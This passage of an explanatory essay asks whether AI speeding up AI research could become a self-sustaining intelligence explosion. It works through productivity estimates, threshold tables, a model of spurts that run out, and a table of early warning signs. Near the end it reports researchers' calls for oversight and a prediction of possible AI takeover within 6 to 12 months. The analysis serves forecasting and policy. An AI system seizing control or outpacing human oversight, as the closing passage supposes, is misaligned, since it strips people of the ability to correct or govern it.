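Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1, the loop sustains itself if each new point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made research at least 15% more productive.

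To estimate the real figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown any gain from AI. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a more than ninefold gain.

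A feedback loop can add a lot to progress even if it can't sustain itself. At 9% a point, each point of progress eventually leads to another 0.56 points, then 0.32 and so on, for a total of about 2.3 including the original point. The 0.56 is Yudkowsky's k. AI would more than double the effect of every outside improvement, but progress would stop accelerating if the outside improvements stopped.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that gains in human tasks overstate gains in research as a whole. But 9% is an average, and they think the effect has probably been growing. If the first eight points made staff only 1.4 times as productive, the last eight must have added about 14% each, which is almost at the threshold.

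The other numbers matter just as much. Their own review of the evidence includes an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. The table shows how changing only the growth rates affects the threshold.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Effort each point must add | Does 9% reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
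| 3 times | 3 times | 1 | 15% | No |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% | Yes |
| 3 times | 5 times | 0.7 | 23% | No |

So the conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining depends on which published growth rate one trusts. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam is more confident that the loop is weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' main figures imply only about 1.8 times. Most of that gap could come from the estimate of productivity. Replacing their fourfold gain with the 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey raises the required strength to about 3.5 to 7 times. Naam says that he could be wrong and that better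 data are needed. Both calculations came out before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### Spurts that run out

The loop might pass the threshold for a while and then fall back. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly picks the low apples, and after that, more time helps very little. A better model is like a taller robot, which can reach a new set of apples. If this is right, each new model would bring a burst of improvements, and the size of the bursts would show whether the loop was getting stronger.

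A spurt can also end because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model involves two operations that each use 50 units of computing. If AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of that, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Efficiency nearly doubles, which could look very much like the start of an explosion while it is happening, but eliminating the improved operation entirely would save only another half a unit.

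Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration that stays narrow. AI might become far better at improving algorithms, writing code and proving theorems, where a computer can check the answers, without improving as much at messier work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) questions the common assumption that general superintelligence would soon follow the automation of AI research. The loop can continue with only the narrow abilities, so a company could have explosive progress on its internal measures while the economy changed fairly slowly. But a narrow system might also discover a much better way of learning, and its progress would then quickly become broad.

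### What would show the loop closing

Some signs would come early enough to serve as a warning, while others would appear only once the jump was under way.

| Observation | What it would suggest | When it would come |
|---|---|---|
| Each new point of ability adds a larger percentage to research effort | The loop is getting closer to sustaining itself | Before a jump, if a company measures every model |
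| Agents find improvements for longer before they run out | Spurts are getting longer | Before |
| Research speeds up a lot when a company adds AI labour but no chips | Experiments aren't the main constraint | Before, if someone runs the test |
| AI chooses and completes whole projects without people | The last human share of the work is disappearing | Shortly before, or at the same time |
| Progress keeps accelerating with staff and computing power fixed | The loop sustains itself | During |
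| Output rises sharply across the economy | The gains are broad | Probably after |

The fifth observation would be the clearest, but companies are unlikely to provide it on purpose, since they keep buying chips and hiring people. Analysts have to estimate how much progress the added chips and staff explain, and they lack some basic data. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI. As an inexpensive substitute for an experiment, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

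Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They suggest that governments reconsider their plans if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Whether Anthropic has reached that mark depends on what "substantially" means. By the company's own index, it passed the mark long ago if AL3 is enough, but is only about halfway there if AL4 is required.

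In September 2026, more than 20 researchers asked governments to prepare before the evidence is conclusive. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to Srugim's *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'*, their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argues that one organisation might come to control the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They warn that it may be too late to act once an explosion begins. They want companies to report regularly on their progress and let in independent auditors, and they propose limits on how much AI may improve in a given period.

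Their argument doesn't require the loop to be self-sustaining already. If the early signs appear only inside companies, governments need access to those signs before knowing whether they matter. The time available could be short even on a gradualist view. Zvi reports that after METR's assessment, Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause.
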